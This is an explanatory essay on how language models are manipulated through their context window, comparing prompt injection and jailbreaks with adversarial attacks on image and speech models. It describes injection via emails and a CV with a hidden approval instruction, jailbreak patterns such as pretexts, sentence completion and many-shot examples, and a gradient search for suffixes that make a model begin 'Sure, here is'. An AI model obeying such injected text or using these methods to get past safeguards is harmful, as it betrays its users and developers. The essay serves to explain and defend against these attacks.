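# How language models are manipulated through their context window, and who is liable for the harm

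## How a language model reads its context window

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The context window is all the text a model can use when it makes a prediction. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or web pages that the surrounding software has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. Companies now connect models to tools such as mailboxes, browsers and command lines, and a model that acts through such tools is called an agent.

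This creates a security problem, because several people write into the same window and they do not all have the same right to decide what the model does. An adversary who controls a small part of the text can sometimes change the model's answer, or cause an agent to send, delete or disclose things against its user's wishes. How these attacks work, and who should pay for the damage, depend a good deal on how the model processes the text in its window.

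### One request, from start to finish

Suppose Maria uses an email assistant. The company that built it gave it standing instructions to help the user with her mail, keep replies short, and never send anything without asking. This morning Maria asked whether the roofer's invoice had arrived, and the assistant replied that it had. Now she asks when the plumber is coming.

The model cannot read the mailbox directly. It can only output text, so it outputs a search request in a format that the surrounding software recognises. The software runs the search, finds an email from the plumber and adds it to the end of the window. The plumber wrote, "I can come on Thursday at ten. Please leave the side gate open." The model then processes the whole window again and produces an answer for Maria.

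By now the window holds text from four sources, and the software labels each stretch with a role tag, a marker that shows where the text came from. OpenAI, in its guide to the format of its gpt-oss models, lists five roles and ranks them for cases where instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, spell out what such tags should convey to a model. Applied to Maria's request, the scheme looks like this:

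| Text in the window | Writer | Role tag | What the tag should convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company | Developer | These outrank the user's messages |
| Two questions | Maria | User | Outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response |
| Notes made before the search | The model | Assistant (reasoning) | The model's own reasoning, to trust and act on |
| Earlier reply, search request | The model | Assistant | The model's own output, to continue from |
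| Email about Thursday | The plumber | Tool | Outside content to use but never to obey |

The software joins all this into a single string. OpenAI's guide gives a complete example, a question about the weather, in which the instructions, the question, the model's reasoning, its tool request and the tool's result follow one another without a break. The string ends just after a marker that opens the assistant's next message, and the model continues the text from there.

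Before the model reads the string, the software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. In OpenAI's format, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight numbers, with 17 standing for the digit 2 and 19 for the digit 4. The tags become numbers too, with 200006 marking the start of a message and 200007 its end. The model uses this list to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens and adds it to the list, and the process repeats until the model produces a token that means "stop". In the reply, Maria reads that the plumber is coming on Thursday at ten and would like the side gate open.

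### Why the computation has no wall in it

The step that carries information from one part of the window to another is called attention. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer it computes three further lists from every token: a query (roughly, what information would be useful at this position), a key (what information this token has to offer) and a value (the information itself). The weight that position *i* gives to token *j* is

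$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* and *k* are the query and key and *d* is their length. The sum runs over all tokens up to and including position *i*. The model adds up the values in proportion to these weights and uses the result to update what it holds at position *i*. When the answer to Maria has reached the point where a day should come, the query there matches the key of "Thursday" in the email, and "Thursday" gets a large weight.

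The exponential of any number is positive, so every earlier token gets some weight, however tiny. The formula has no term for who wrote token *j*, so "Please leave the side gate open" goes through the same arithmetic as "never send anything without asking".

Role tags also work through attention. Each tag is a token that the text after it can draw on, so training can teach a model to treat text after a tool tag differently from text after a user tag. This learned tendency competes with the influence of everything else in the window. Well-built software prevents outsiders from forging tags by turning any lookalike characters in an email into ordinary tokens. This protection is limited because models also infer who is speaking from how the text sounds, a failure that Ye and colleagues call role confusion.

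SQL, the language programs use to query databases, once had a weakness similar to that of language models. A visitor could type a command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the command in advance so that the database can never interpret the visitor's text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that nothing equivalent exists inside a language model, where "there is only ever 'next token'". NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens prompt injection to SQL injection in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems because data and instructions share a channel in both. The two agencies agree on the diagnosis, but David C objects that the comparison leads engineers to expect the same fix.

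Google's security engineers also acknowledged in 2025 that current architectures do not rigorously separate the parts of a prompt. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the passage in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). This separation is also missing at the first step, where tokens become embeddings. The digit 2 is token number 17 whether the developer, Maria or the plumber typed it, and an ordinary model gives it the same embedding each time. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions from the first layer onward.

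A harder problem is that the plumber's sentence about the gate is an instruction, but one meant for Maria. If she tells the assistant to do whatever the plumber needs, and it controls the gate, she wants it to act on that sentence. So whether a sentence counts as data or instruction can depend on what someone else in the window has said. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) formally defines the separation and gives a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone, but only for models that handle a single exchange.

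### What training adds

The process described so far is how a language model continues text. The model's tendencies, including any tendency to treat text according to its role tag, come from training, which developers carry out in stages.

In pretraining, the model receives passages from an enormous collection of text and predicts each next token. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, notes that the original GPT-3, given a bare factual question, often repeated the question or produced variations on it. Either response is a reasonable guess at how a document might continue. A base model also has no particular disposition to refuse, so if a dangerous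 manual is a plausible continuation, it will tend to write one.

Instruction training continues the process on pairs of instructions and good responses, until the most likely text to follow an instruction is a response to it. Developers can also teach the tag format at this stage. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on a specific tag format and warns that the models will not work correctly without it.

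Refusal training usually relies on human preferences. Developers collect prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, have the model write several answers to each, and ask people which answers they prefer. A second network learns from these choices to score answers as the people would. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The model then politely refuses most harmful requests, because the training has concentrated probability on a narrow range of acceptable replies. But a refusal is still a prediction of what text comes next, and other text in the context window can make it less likely. Millière also cites evidence that such training changes which abilities a model tends to use without erasing the others.

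A model's weights stay fixed after training, but it can still learn a new task from its context window, an ability known as in-context learning. Millière gives the example of a prompt that pairs English sentences with their French translations ("I love music" with "J'aime la musique") and ends with an untranslated English sentence, "The farmer grows vegetables". The most likely continuation is the French translation, even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Without the earlier pairs, a translation is no longer the most likely continuation. Developers rely on the same ability when they steer a model with written instructions instead of retraining it, as Maria's email company does.

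Millière argues that this makes the vulnerability hard to remove. A model is useful because text in its window can redirect it, and that text can include an adversary's. The argument suggests that a model that ignored more of its window would be safer but less useful, though it does not prove that no model could learn whose instructions to follow.

### Two kinds of adversary

In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic recognises three "principals" who are entitled to redirect a model: Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. Sending Maria an email does not make the plumber, or anyone else, a principal.

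Some adversaries are users who write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user wants the forbidden output, sees every reply, and can rephrase and try again. Any harm usually falls on other people or on the developer's reputation.

Other attackers never use the system themselves, but write an email, a web page or a CV and wait for a model to process it. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model obeys as if it came from someone entitled to instruct it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Here the user is the victim. The recruiter did nothing wrong and may never learn why that candidate got an interview. NIST makes the same distinction, based on whether the attacker controls the queries sent to the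 model or the resources it draws on.

Writers use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Willison, who says he coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, treats jailbreaking as a separate issue. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a blog post about an earlier NIST taxonomy, he objected that the institute had filed jailbreaking under prompt injection. Millière uses "prompt injection" for attacks that others would call jailbreaks, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. An attack can also combine the two, as when an outsider plants a jailbreak in a web page. Willison cares about the distinction because developers who think prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into embarrassing its maker conclude that it isn't their problem, even when they connect the chatbot to a mailbox.

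### Meaning, form and context

Attacks on language models "primarily exploit semantic, syntactic, and contextual vulnerabilities", according to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, February 2026). In vision and speech, adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err, often rely instead on numerical changes to an image or recording that are too small for a person to notice.

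They do not define the three terms, but a harmless example can illustrate them. A bookshop's chatbot might have instructions never to reveal the ending of a detective novel.

- **Semantic** weaknesses concern meaning. A customer claims to be proofreading the new edition and asks the chatbot to check a summary of the last chapter. The request is for the same secret, but the story around it makes disclosure seem proper.
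- **Syntactic** weaknesses concern form. The customer offers no story and types "The murderer turns out to be", leaving the sentence for the chatbot to finish. A model that has learned to decline questions about endings may not decline a gap. Spelling and encoding tricks fit here too, if one takes "syntactic" loosely.
- **Contextual** weaknesses concern what else is in the window. The customer pastes in twenty questions about other novels, each followed by an answer that reveals the ending, and then asks about this one. In-context learning favours a twenty-first answer of the same kind.

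The categories overlap. The proofreader's story is context as well as meaning, and a real attack may use all three categories at once. The prompt injection in the recruiter's pile is also contextual in another sense, because its effect depends on the model losing track of whose words it is processing.

Kadali and Papalexakis draw the contrast in their survey of related work. They do not test it in their own experiment, in which they look for signs of jailbreaks in a model's internal activity. They also hedge both halves, with "often" for vision and speech and "primarily" for language, so a few exceptions would not refute the claim. It would be doubtful if many successful attacks on language models used strings with no recognisable meaning or grammar, or if attacks on vision and speech systems commonly used changes that anyone could see or hear.

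## How imperceptible changes fool vision and speech models

An image classifier picks a label for a picture, such as "bus" or "ostrich", from a fixed list. It receives the picture as numbers: a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three brightness values per pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers. A speech recogniser also receives a recording as numbers, often 16,000 per second. Since 2013, researchers have made such models err by changing these numbers very slightly, and much of the theory of adversarial examples comes from that work.

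### A bounded change to the input

Let *x* be the picture, *y* its correct label and *f* the classifier. The attacker looks for a change *d*, or perturbation, such that

$$f(x+d) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \le \varepsilon$$

In words, the classifier must misclassify the altered picture, and the change must be no larger than ε. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer *t* in advance, so the first condition becomes *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*.

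The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The max norm is the largest change to any single value. Under a max-norm bound of ε, the attacker may alter every value in the picture, but none by more than ε.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a reason for using the max norm. Digital images often store each brightness value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are 1/255 apart, and the file discards anything finer. A classifier should therefore ignore a change smaller than this in every value. In practice, experimenters allow larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the usual bound is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

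The experimenters want a change that a person would not notice, and a small norm is a rough substitute for that. Moving a whole picture one pixel to the left changes many values by a lot, yet hardly anyone would see the difference. Experimenters use the norm because a computer can calculate it instantly while searching for an attack.

### Many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is the easiest place to see how such small changes can matter. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose a high score means "bus". A change *d* moves the score by

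$$\sum_i w_i d_i$$

The attacker lowers the score as far as the bound allows by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative one. These changes all lower the score, so together they reduce it by ε*mn*, where *n* is the number of values and *m* is the average magnitude of the weights.

If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each of the picture's 150,528 values changes by 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, when each change has the same sign as its weight. If the attacker chooses the signs at random, most of the terms cancel, and the typical movement grows only with the square root of the number of values. Here that is about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

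If a classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, a drop of 5.9 in the score lowers the probability of "bus" from 95% to 5%. The random change moves that probability by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

Deep networks are not linear, but over a short distance a straight line often approximates them well. Let *L* be the loss, the number that training tries to reduce because it measures how wrong the model's output is. Let *g* be its gradient with respect to the picture, a list of slopes that gives how fast the loss rises as each input value increases. For a small change,

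$$L(x+d) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i d_i$$

This is the same sum as before with *g* in place of *w*, so the same reasoning gives the change that raises the loss most:

$$d = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes little extra work because it uses the same gradient calculation that developers run to train a network, except that the attacker adjusts the picture instead of the weights. The attacker needs a copy of the model, and most of the experiments in this section assume they have one. The method can be applied to any network that takes images as input, including language models that accept pictures.

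A straight-line approximation gets less accurate with distance, so a stronger attack takes several smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and brings any value that exceeds the bound back within it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes this method, projected gradient descent, as a more powerful version of the one-step attack.

### The first experiments on images

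In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a slightly different method. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to an image, in the Euclidean norm, that would produce it. They made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label randomly chosen photographs as ostriches. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

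In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a classifier still identified 51% of the digits correctly after random noise had made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Some of the altered digits also fooled networks that the attack had never used. Examples built against one small network caused errors on another 20% of the time, while larger random noise caused none. Networks trained on entirely separate digit images shared some mistakes too. An attacker without a copy of the target model can therefore build an attack against a substitute, and it may also work on the target.

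A year later Goodfellow and colleagues tested the gradient sign method. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The bound in both tests was 0.25, a quarter of the full brightness range, so the changes were visible. But the digits are almost purely black and white, and people could still read them easily. On a photograph, a change about the size of the smallest brightness step was enough to alter the answer of GoogLeNet, a much larger network.

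### Hiding a sentence in a recording

Speech was harder to attack, because a recogniser has to produce a whole sentence. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, managed it against Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser. They measured the loudness of the change relative to the recording, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(d) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i |d_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

This is again the max norm of the change, divided by the peak of the original sound and expressed in decibels. A negative result means the change is quieter than the recording, and every further −20 dB divides its amplitude by ten.

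Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten incorrect transcriptions for each. Every attack made DeepSpeech write the target phrase without a single misspelling. The average change was −31 dB, so its peak amplitude was about 1/35 of the recording's. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. In 95% of cases, the change was between −15 and −45 dB.

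Researchers could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, but this took a louder change, averaging −20 dB. Making it ignore speech was easier and took a change of less than −45 dB. None of the minimal attacks worked after the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded again, which limited their practical use.

A quiet change to a recording can still be audible. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) asked listeners whether they heard any background noise in individual recordings. The listeners reported noise in 66% of the samples made by Carlini and Wagner's method, compared with 19% of the unaltered ones.

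Later attacks got around this by exploiting the fact that a loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. MP3 compression relies on the same effect, calculating which parts of a recording a listener cannot hear and discarding them. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) used that calculation to decide where to add hidden commands. Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribed the commands in up to 98% of cases. Test listeners understood the original speech as well as before and never made out the hidden command.

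Qin and colleagues first found a small change to the audio that produced the target sentence, then adjusted it, penalising any part too loud for the recording to mask. All 1,000 of their attacks on Google's Lingvo recogniser worked. Listeners reported noise in 23% of the altered samples, statistically indistinguishable from the 19% for clean audio. But when they heard both versions side by side, they picked the clean one as more natural 66% of the time.

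Adapting the speech attack to work despite echoes made it much easier to hear. In simulated rooms, the inaudible version never worked. A version designed for rooms, with masking, succeeded about half the time, but 83% of listeners heard noise in it, compared with 6% for clean audio. *Imperio* (2019) later demonstrated attacks in real rooms, including some that worked even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. So Kadali and Papalexakis were right to say only that attacks on vision and speech "often" rely on changes people cannot perceive. The best evidence that changes can be imperceptible comes from attacks that feed a file directly into the model.

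### Why the weakness exists

Szegedy and colleagues thought adversarial examples were rare pockets in the space of possible images, which random sampling would almost never hit, and that they arose because deep networks were too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the networks are too close to linear. Designers prefer components that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train, but in a nearly linear model many small changes add up, as in the example above.

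The success of a one-step attack that assumes linearity is good evidence for this view, as is the way mistakes carry over between models. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. But the explanation fits speech less well. Carlini and Wagner found that a single gradient step could garble a transcription but could not produce a chosen phrase. They attributed this to the initial sound processing and DeepSpeech's recurrent network, which runs again for each short slice of the recording. Together these make the model's response far from linear.

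Linearity also leaves open why the weights should point in directions that look like noise to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that those directions carry real information. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and call any numerical property of a picture a feature *f*. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

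$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst change the bound allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|d\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+d)\Big] > 0$$

The shape of a dog's ears and a faint texture common in photographs of dogs might both help a model recognize dogs, but an imperceptible change to the image might reverse only the texture. Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so the model will use the texture as readily as the ears. An attacker can then fool the model by reversing the texture without changing the ears.

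In their main experiment, the researchers take a picture of a dog, for example, alter it imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier classifies it as a cat, and label it "cat". They do this for a whole training set, so almost every label looks wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these pictures still does well on normal, correctly labelled ones. Since the visible content of the training pictures didn't match their labels, the new classifier must have learned something about real cats from the tiny changes.

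In a companion experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that an attack-resistant model uses. A classifier trained on these pictures in the ordinary way, without any attacks, resisted attacks well. This suggests that vulnerability to attack comes partly from the training data.

The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples are just glitches. They do not show that every adversarial example exploits useful features, and Ilyas and colleagues cite constructed examples that do not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from models trained on labelled images. The features might help with that task but be of little use for others.

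The two explanations are largely compatible. Linearity explains how small changes add up, and predictive features explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit. But they suggest different remedies. A better network design might solve the problem if linearity is the main cause. If the data contain fragile but useful patterns, any network trained only for accuracy will tend to learn them, so developers have to discourage this explicitly.

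### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training does so by attacking the model while it learns. At each step the training software looks for a damaging change to each picture, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered picture right:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+d),\, y)\Big]$$

θ stands for the weights. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part is the developer's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deep network with an early version of this method, giving normal and altered digits equal weight, and cut its error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, because random changes nearly cancel out, as in the linear example, so training rarely includes a hard case.

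Modern versions of adversarial training use projected gradient descent to find the perturbations the model trains on. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with ten attack steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It scores each model by robust accuracy, the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models in the leaderboard's catalogue. The top performers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes) use *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small fluctuations of an adversarially trained network's internal features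 around their averages.

| Test and bound | Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | RobustBench, 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training as of 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | RobustBench, 2020 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust model, from 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel, 2026 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust model, from 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel, 2026 |

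This is real progress, but it took more than a decade, and the problem is tiny by current standards. The protection also lowers accuracy on normal pictures, where the best undefended models reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

To estimate what more computing power could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes, fitted a curve to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level with existing methods would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked pictures, because the attack had changed roughly one picture in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A bound of 8/255 therefore does not always prevent an attack from changing what people see in pictures this small, and no model should be expected to score 100%.

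A model can resist small changes and still classify pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time. The design guarantees that average, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models must match each choice. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3%.

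### Guarantees from random noise

A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on which attacks are tested, and a stronger attack could lower it. The RobustBench leaderboard of 2020 included four published defences with accuracy below 2% under AutoAttack. Certification aims to remove this uncertainty by proving that no attack within a given bound can succeed.

Randomized smoothing is a way to do this for large networks. It runs the classifier on many copies of the picture, each with fresh random noise, and returns the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) treats the case of normally distributed noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability *p*, greater than one half, then no change with a Euclidean norm below

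$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 99% becomes 2.33.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds, one of noisy copies of the original picture and one of noisy copies of the attacked picture. If the distance between the clouds is small compared with the spread of the noise, they overlap so much that a label with 99% of the votes in one cannot lose its majority in the other. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internal workings. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a general form of this guarantee, which holds for every possible classifier and depends on the distance between two noise distributions.

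With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so this radius covers a change of about 2.7/255 to every value, well below the usual 8/255. More noise would widen the radius if *p* stayed the same, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise, which lowers *p*. The software estimates *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a high probability chosen in advance, such as 99.9%.

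A certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, so the answer may still be wrong. It also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. A sticker on a road sign can alter a patch of pixels far more than that, even if drivers would still read the sign correctly.

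## Why attacks on text take a different form

An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep the change within a bound ε, so that the correct label stays the same. Researchers could not carry this set-up over to language models unchanged, because text has no equivalent of a very faint change and a jailbreak has no correct label to preserve.

### No small steps

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness from 0.500 to 0.504, on a scale from 0 to 1, without anyone seeing the difference. Tokens cannot be changed slightly in this way, because their numbers are only positions in a list. Every edit to text replaces, adds or removes at least one whole token, and a reader can usually see it. For example, replacing one 2 with a 4 turns "2 + 2" into "2 + 4".

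A visible edit may still leave the meaning intact. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a classifier that read news reports letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. One report described the mood in the South African township of Soweto on its 100th birthday. Changing the last letter of "mood" to a P changed the classifier's answer from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95%. Such typos lowered people's median accuracy on the same task only from 87.5% to 85.7%.

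Swapping whole words is riskier because it can change the meaning. If an attacker changes "this was a good movie" to "this was a bad movie", the classifier should change its output. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. Under these rules they could fool a film-review classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. One was a scathing review in which they changed "good" to "terrific".

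Rules like these are the textual substitute for ε, but they work less well. A computer can calculate a norm instantly, but it has no formula for whether two sentences mean the same thing or sound equally natural. A language model can be asked to decide, but its judgments can differ from people's. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) altered eight-word sentences in ways that one model accepted and another did not. One model, ELECTRA, rated "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys" at least as likely as the original sentence, "Luke has a ton of experience with winning". The 100 English speakers in the study consistently preferred the original sentences, even over alterations that the best of the nine models had accepted. Those models were far weaker than current ones, so a current model would probably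 do better.

### No label to preserve

Image attacks are limited to small changes because a large change can alter the correct answer. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that jailbreaks need no such limit, because a forbidden reply is forbidden whatever the input was. For example, the bookshop's chatbot must not reveal the ending of the detective novel however the customer asks, so a customer trying to extract it may type anything.

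Let *M*(*x*) be the model's reply to an input *x*, and let *H* be a test that gives 1 for a forbidden reply and 0 for any other. The attacker has to

$$\text{find any } x \text{ such that } H(M(x)) = 1$$

The image attacker's condition contained an original picture, a change *d* and a limit ε. All three have gone.

| | Image attack | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | Every pixel | The user's messages | An email, web page or file |
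| Limit on the change | No value moves by more than ε | None | None, unless someone may read the text first |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | A reply that breaks the developer's rules | Something the user did not want |
| How to check | Compare two labels | Judge the reply | Often easy: did the assistant send the email? |

An attacker who has a copy of the model can also retrain it. This would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can ruin their own copy. But retraining can help someone who wants dangerous information from a language model, even if it damages the model's other abilities.

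Without limits, it is also unclear what should count as an attack. A customer who types out the novel's ending and asks the chatbot to repeat it will get a forbidden reply but learn nothing new. Rando and colleagues cite this kind of request as a trivial attack that reveals no new weakness, and note that researchers have no agreed standard for excluding it.

The test *H* is even harder to define. Early experiments searched the reply for certain phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of about thirty phrases, including "I'm sorry", "As an AI", "illegal" and "Hello!". This measure would count an irrelevant reply, such as a soup recipe, as a success, and would reject a full answer to the request if it opened with "Hello!".

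Most researchers now ask another language model to judge the reply. Rando and colleagues list several faults in this method. Judges often count any reply that isn't a refusal as harmful, and attackers can fool them. A defence may also score well only because its filter resembles the judge, so that both miss the same replies. Even people struggle to tell working instructions from useless ones if they lack the expertise.

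*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found noise at every stage of these experiments, from small datasets to unreliable judges, and concluded that it can make it impossible to compare attacks or defences fairly. Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues (2025) later released a shared toolbox with twelve attacks and seven datasets, because many existing implementations contained bugs or could not be compared. Researchers who use the toolbox can run the same tests but still disagree about what counts as "harmful".

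### Has the field stalled?

Rando and colleagues, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, claim in the subtitle of their position paper that research on attacks against language models "is not making any progress". They argue that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, in a field that made slow progress even when the attacks were small changes to pictures.

Attacks on text are harder to defend against because there is no definition of which changes an attacker is permitted to make. Adversarial training and randomized smoothing, the main defences for images, both depend on a bound on those changes. Without one, developers have no worst case to train on and no radius to certify. They instead train on known attacks and add filters, but cannot say exactly what the result guarantees. Evaluation is also harder because companies change their products without announcing it, so two researchers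 who test the same chatbot a month apart may be testing different systems.

One of several replies that Rando and colleagues discuss is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. But a model can reveal forbidden information in pieces. The bookshop's customer could ask whether the butler is alive in the final chapter, then whether the doctor has an alibi, and work out the murderer from answers that each look harmless.

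Others reply that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but say that models have barely improved against the worst ones, which a determined attacker will look for. Others argue that the field looks stuck only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones, but the real problems are still hard.

I think newer experiments offer a stronger reply than any of these: some attacks on text do have an exact test.

 

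Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. An attack succeeds if an irrelevant passage outranks a relevant one, so they could measure robustness without judging what is harmful. They found that combining several kinds of adversarial training made the models more robust and better at their ordinary work.

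The same experiments support part of the pessimists' case. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Models also looked more robust than they were when the attacker had fewer search steps, so a weak defence could have passed a test that used too few steps.

Rando and colleagues also recommend exact sub-problems of this kind, so that objection weakens their subtitle more than their argument. The argument is most convincing for harmful replies and weaker for prompt injection, where they concede that the attacker's goal is often clear and a test can check whether the assistant sent an email. But the space of possible attacks is just as unlimited for prompt injection.

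### Searching for a string of tokens

The closest textual relative of the image attack also follows the gradient. Suppose an attacker may add 20 tokens to the end of a request, each from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of possible strings is

$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$$

A computer that tested a billion strings per second would need 10⁹¹ seconds to test every candidate, so the attacker needs a way to tell which strings are worth trying.

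First the search needs a goal that a computer can calculate. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, aimed only for the opening words of a compliant reply. For the bookshop's chatbot, the target *t* might be "Sure, here is how the novel ends". The loss is low when the model gives those *T* tokens a high probability after the attacker's input *x*:

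$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Getting the model to begin complying is a proxy for what the attacker wants. It works because a model that has begun to comply will usually carry on, just as any text tends to continue the way it started. A complete reply would be a worse target, since the attacker may not know the ending and the model could word it in many ways. "Sure" alone would be too loose a target. Zou and colleagues note that adding "Nevermind, tell me a joke" to the prompt would make "Sure" more likely, but the model would then tell a joke.

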